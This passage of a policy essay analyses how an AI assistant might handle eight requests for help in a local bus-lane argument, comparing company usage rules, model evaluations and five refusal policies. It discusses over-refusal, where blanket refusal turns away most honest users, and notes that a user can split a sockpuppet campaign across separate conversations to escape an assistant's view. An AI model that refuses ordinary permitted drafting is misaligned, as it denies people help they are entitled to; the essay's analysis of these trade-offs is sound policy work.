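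The exception is sensible, since an assistant without it couldn't write dialogue for a play. If Claude writes "I waited forty minutes on Tuesday" for the resident, Claude isn't claiming to have waited for a bus. But the neighbours will read the sentence as the resident's sincere claim, so whether Claude should write it depends on whether it would wrong them, which is a question about harm. Claude's own honesty matters more in request 7, because an opponent who sincerely asks an overnight program whether it is an AI is asking Claude.

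Anthropic's usage policy once broadly prohibited campaign and lobbying content. In September 2025, the company narrowed the ban to political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. The revised policy seems less restrictive than OpenAI's for a paid supporter who argues openly.

The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI directly addressed two of the eight requests. It barred misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health, and claims that a human alone had created AI-generated content, if the aim in either case was to deceive. OpenAI similarly says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that it enforces its rules against "deception about the origin of AI-generated content". A user who falsely denies the assistant's help may therefore break either company's rules.

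### What assistants actually do

A model may not follow the rules its company publishes. *SpecEval* (2025) turned companies' published rules into test prompts and had language models judge the answers. Across 16 models, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%, and GPT-4.1 did worse on the rule against political manipulation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) released OpenAI's own tests for the Model Spec.

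A 2024 experiment by Angus Williams and colleagues tested requests more like the resident's. They gave 13 models 2,200 requests for material that could serve a disinformation campaign around British elections, along with 50 harmless requests about elections. Most of the models largely complied with the malicious requests. The few that refused them also refused harmless ones, and were more likely to refuse when the request came from a right-wing perspective.

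In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models with pairs of requests that approached the same political subject from opposite sides. A Claude model graded whether each pair got equally good help, and the scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these tests used models that are now outdated, and no published test seems to have given current assistants requests like the resident's.

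Such a test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could make each request once as a supporter of the bus lane and once as an opponent, and vary how openly the user admits the deception. If an assistant refused 5% of one side's requests and 10% of the other's, they would need about 430 independent requests from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

Rules like these matter more now that OpenAI relies mainly on them to limit political persuasion. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability under its safety framework. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming.

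### Five policies and eight requests

None of the published rules was written for a neighbour arguing about a bus lane. An assistant could handle such arguments under one of five simpler policies:

- Refuse contentious drafting: it won't write comments on a disputed public question.
- Draft without conditions: it writes whatever the user asks for.
- Label every draft: it adds a line such as "AI-drafted" to everything it writes.
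- Mention the venue's rule: it writes the draft and, if it knows the forum's rule, tells the user.
- Refuse to deceive: it writes the draft unless the request involves a false identity, hidden pay, an invented crowd or unattended posting that conceals itself.

The table assumes the resident has told the assistant the relevant facts, such as not being a nurse. The last row is for comparison.

| Request | Refuse contentious drafting | Draft without conditions | Label every draft | Mention the venue's rule | Refuse to deceive |
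|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct my grammar | Corrects it, if editing isn't drafting | Corrects it | Adds a label that overstates the help | Corrects it and mentions any ban | Corrects it |
| 2. Turn my notes into a reply | Refuses | Drafts | Drafts with a label | Drafts and mentions the rule | Drafts |
| 3. Write the strongest answer | Refuses | Drafts | Drafts with a label | Drafts and mentions the rule | Drafts |
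| 4. Say I am a nurse | Refuses | Writes the lie | Writes the lie with a label | Writes the lie and mentions the rule | Refuses |
| 5. Leave out the bus company's money | Refuses | Leaves it out | Discloses the AI but not the money | Leaves it out and mentions the rule | Drafts only if the comment states the payment |
| 6. Write twelve replies for different accounts | Refuses | Writes them | Writes twelve labelled replies | Writes them and mentions the rule | Refuses |
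| 7. Keep answering overnight | Refuses | Answers | Labels each answer | Answers and mentions any bot rule | Answers only if it identifies itself as a program |
| 8. Deny that I use AI, falsely | Refuses | Writes the lie | Adds a label that contradicts the denial | Writes the lie and mentions the rule | Not on its list, but should refuse |
| A true denial by someone wrongly accused | Refuses | Writes it | Adds a label that looks like a confession | Writes it and mentions the rule | Writes it |

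If the resident wrote a comment and the assistant only corrected the grammar, the label "AI-drafted" would be false. "AI-edited" would be accurate, but the resident would have to disclose changes as small as two moved commas. The assistant could skip the label for light edits, but then it would have to decide which edits count as light, a line that LessWrong's moderators found hard to define.

A label is more useful for request 3, where the assistant wrote the words. But the resident can delete it before posting, and anyone who cares only about being trusted often has an incentive to. A labelled draft would still break Hacker News's ban.

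Refusing to deceive is awkward in request 5 because it penalises candour. A resident who mentions the bus company's money and asks the assistant to leave it out has to disclose it or write the comment without help, while one who never mentions it gets a draft. People will soon learn to tell the assistant less. The refusal still helps a resident who hadn't realised that the payment mattered, and the assistant can make honesty easy by starting the draft with "The bus company pays me to support this, but I'd use the lane anyway", if that is true.

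The assistant should also consider what the company pays the user to do. A bus driver is paid to drive and may be posting on their own initiative after years of sitting in traffic, so the assistant shouldn't treat them as a hired advocate. Including "I drive the 14" in the comment is better than silence or a formal declaration because it discloses the driver's interest and makes the comment more informative.

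The request for twelve voices is easy to refuse because it mentions different accounts. Without that detail, the same request could come from a novelist writing a scene at a public meeting, a teacher preparing a class debate or a resident who wants to choose one version from twelve. The assistant should help all of them, so it can't refuse every request for several voices just because a sockpuppet operator might make one.

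Real requests also mix these cases. Suppose the resident pastes in a finished comment containing the nurse story and asks only for a grammar check. An assistant that doesn't know the story is false should correct the grammar. If the resident has admitted making the story up, better grammar might make the lie more convincing, so the assistant should offer to correct a version without the story.

### The false denial

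A false denial of AI use doesn't fit any of the four deceptions on the list, since the resident may be a real, unpaid neighbour with one account and a sincere opinion. If wording is the user's own business, the question "Did you use AI?" may seem intrusive, and lying may seem a reasonable way to protect privacy. This argument has some force when an honest answer would lead strangers to ask about a disability.

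A user who is asked whether AI wrote their replies can protect their privacy without lying, by writing "I'd rather talk about the bus lane" or not answering. The opponent may remain suspicious, but they haven't been lied to. They may have asked because they were deciding whether to spend the evening on a reply, and a false denial would make them decide based on false information. It also makes other people's honest denials harder to believe. An assistant that refuses to deceive should therefore refuse to write a denial it knows is false, as Google's and OpenAI's rules on the origin of AI content suggest.

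If an assistant wrote the disputed comment earlier in the same conversation, it has good evidence against the user's claim "I wrote every word of that". It can always tell that "I never use AI" is false, because the user is asking an AI to write it.

Now suppose the user wrote the disputed comment alone, as Jenny Campbell did when Reddit users accused her of using AI. The user opens a new conversation, pastes in the comment and the accusation, and asks for a calm denial. A liar could give the assistant exactly the same text and request. The assistant can't use the comment's style to tell whether the user is lying, because the user's natural style may have prompted the accusation.

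As a rough calculation, suppose 60 people are accused of using AI to write a comment and 50 of them are innocent, in line with the earlier estimate that five in six accusations might be wrong. Those who did use AI are presumably more likely to ask an assistant to write their denial. If 80% of them do, and only 10% of the innocent people do, the assistant receives eight dishonest requests and five honest ones. If it refused them all, it would turn away five wrongly accused people and only inconvenience the eight liars, who can each type "I wrote it myself" in a few seconds.

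The assistant should therefore believe the user unless something in the conversation contradicts them. It can write "I wrote that comment myself" and leave out any wider claim about never using AI. It should also warn the user that a polished denial may look like proof of the accusation. If Claude writes the denial, the text may also carry a watermark, which would not be evidence about the disputed comment but could easily confuse people. A plain sentence in the user's own words, with an earlier draft of the comment if they kept one, would probably work better.

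A resident who did use an assistant can still answer the accusation honestly. "AI helped me write it, but I checked the traffic count and I'll answer questions about it" is a good reply if the resident has checked the count. If not, the assistant can suggest checking it now.

### What refusals cost, and what an assistant can't see

Refusing to draft anything contentious would prevent the most deception, but it would also turn away the largest number of honest people. If 1,000 people asked for help in local disputes and 20 of them openly asked for something deceptive, the assistant would also refuse the 980 legitimate requests. Although fluent writers would manage without help, a resident who learned English at forty might drop out of the argument.

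An assistant that refuses only deception does much better, but it still makes mistakes. If it wrongly suspects 2% of the 980 honest users, it refuses about 20 of them, as many as the people it was trying to stop. The harm depends on how it refuses. A nurse who is told only "I can't help with that" doesn't get the help she needed. If the assistant instead asks what she saw and offers to write it up, she only has to send one more message.

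An assistant also sees only part of the argument. It can't see other accounts, so someone who wants to pose as twelve people can ask for one reply in each of twelve conversations. It may not know where the user will post, and a rule it learned in training may be out of date. Hacker News and the EA Forum, for example, both changed their rules in 2026. If it can search the web, it should open the rules page before mentioning a rule. It usually can't check factual claims either, such as whether an ambulance got stuck last winter.

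OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the 2025 Model Spec, noting that spam and similar misuse depend on what people do with a text after the model writes it. The company therefore deals with such misuse mainly at the level of the whole system. A company can detect that one account has requested hundreds of supportive comments in different conversations, while the model has access only to the current conversation. But finding such patterns requires examining users' conversations, and few people would want a company to do that because of an argument about buses.

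The user can also switch to another assistant or to an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without the company's controls. A refusal will probably do most to discourage people who want a lot of deceptive text and can't easily get it elsewhere. The resident could easily write the one-sentence nurse story without an assistant. Typing twelve 90-word replies at 30 words a minute takes 36 minutes, and making them sound like different people takes longer. An overnight program is even harder to replace by hand.

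The assistant must also treat both sides alike. If it refuses to invent a nurse for a supporter of the lane, it should also refuse an opponent who asks for an invented shopkeeper who lost half her customers. Refusing all contentious drafting can favour one side even though the rule applies to everyone, because somebody has to decide what is contentious. A plan that the council already backs may look like ordinary local news, while the campaign against it looks political. The organised side can also pay human writers if the assistant refuses.

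This is one reason to base refusals on deception, which the assistant can identify without deciding who is right about the lane. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey according to their own view of the social good. An assistant that helped only people whose cause it favoured would be doing that, and it could sway many local arguments in the same direction.

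### Combining the rule reminder with the refusal to deceive

Mentioning the venue's rule and refusing to deceive work well together. A reminder helps honest users who don't know what the forum expects, but it won't stop a liar. Refusing to deceive blocks the nurse story, but it would let an honest user unknowingly break Hacker News's rule.

For request 2, suppose the resident names the forum, which asks members to label AI-written comments, and gives the assistant these notes: "14 stuck at bakery lights ten mins most mornings, late for my shift at the garden centre twice, next town got a bus lane and its high street's still there". The assistant could return this draft:

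> Most mornings the 14 gets stuck at the lights by the bakery for ten minutes. It has made me late for my shift at the garden centre twice. The next town got a bus lane, and its high street is still there.

Below the draft, the assistant could add: "I haven't claimed that trade improved in the next town, because that isn't in your notes. This forum asks people to label AI-written comments, so you could add 'AI-drafted from my notes' or rewrite this in your own words." The draft is plain, but the resident can check every claim against the notes in a few seconds. The assistant also leaves the decision about the label to the resident.

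For request 4, the resident then writes, "Say I'm a nurse and I've seen ambulances stuck there too." The resident works at a garden centre, so this is probably untrue, but some people have two jobs. The assistant could reply, "If you've seen that as a nurse, what happened, and roughly when? I'll use only those details. If you haven't, I won't write it as your experience, but I can help you ask the ambulance service whether the junction delays its crews."

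A real nurse can answer the assistant's question in one sentence and gets a better comment, without invented details such as a wet Tuesday or a six-minute wait. If a resident replies "just make something up", the assistant refuses and suggests a way to find real evidence. A resident who is determined to lie can still supply a false story, and the assistant will probably write it. But the resident must then invent the details and lie to the assistant as well, so they can't later blame the software for making the story up.

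In 2025, OpenAI told its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, and to assume good intentions when the intent was unclear. This reply comes close to breaking the first rule, but its question is easier to defend because the assistant also needs the answer to write an accurate comment. Demanding proof of a nursing licence would go much too far.

### Objections from the three views

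People who regard drafting as ordinary help may find these requirements officious, since a human editor would fix the comment and hand it back, and adults can read a forum's rules for themselves. They may also object that the assistant insists on disclosing the bus company's money even where the law might not require it. A reminder in every message would be tiresome, so the assistant should mention a rule once and then drop it. Mowshowitz quotes a similar passage from the new Model Spec, under which the model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email but shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. The payment is different because the neighbours also have an interest in knowing about it, and a conscientious human ghostwriter could decline to hide it too.

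Request 3 is the weak point for people who want each other's own words, because the resident might post the assistant's answer unread and unlabelled. The assistant can make this less likely by asking what the resident thinks before it writes, keeping the draft short and pointing out which claims the resident didn't supply. It could give its source for the junction's capacity and suggest cutting the figure if the resident can't explain it. But it can't make the resident read the draft. A forum can ban AI drafts, and the resident will at least learn of the ban from the reminder. Without a ban, the objection largely stands.

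People most concerned about fake people and invented crowds have the opposite complaint, that the refusals stop only those who admit what they are doing. A professional astroturfer won't mention twelve accounts, but will ask for one sincere-sounding comment at a time or run their own model. One assistant's refusals can't stop such a campaign, so platforms and AI companies have to look for it across many accounts. Refusals are more useful against casual deception, such as when a resident, annoyed late at night, asks for a comment in the voice of a nurse because it would help win the argument. That resident may never have planned to deceive anyone, and might accept an offer to write to the ambulance service instead.
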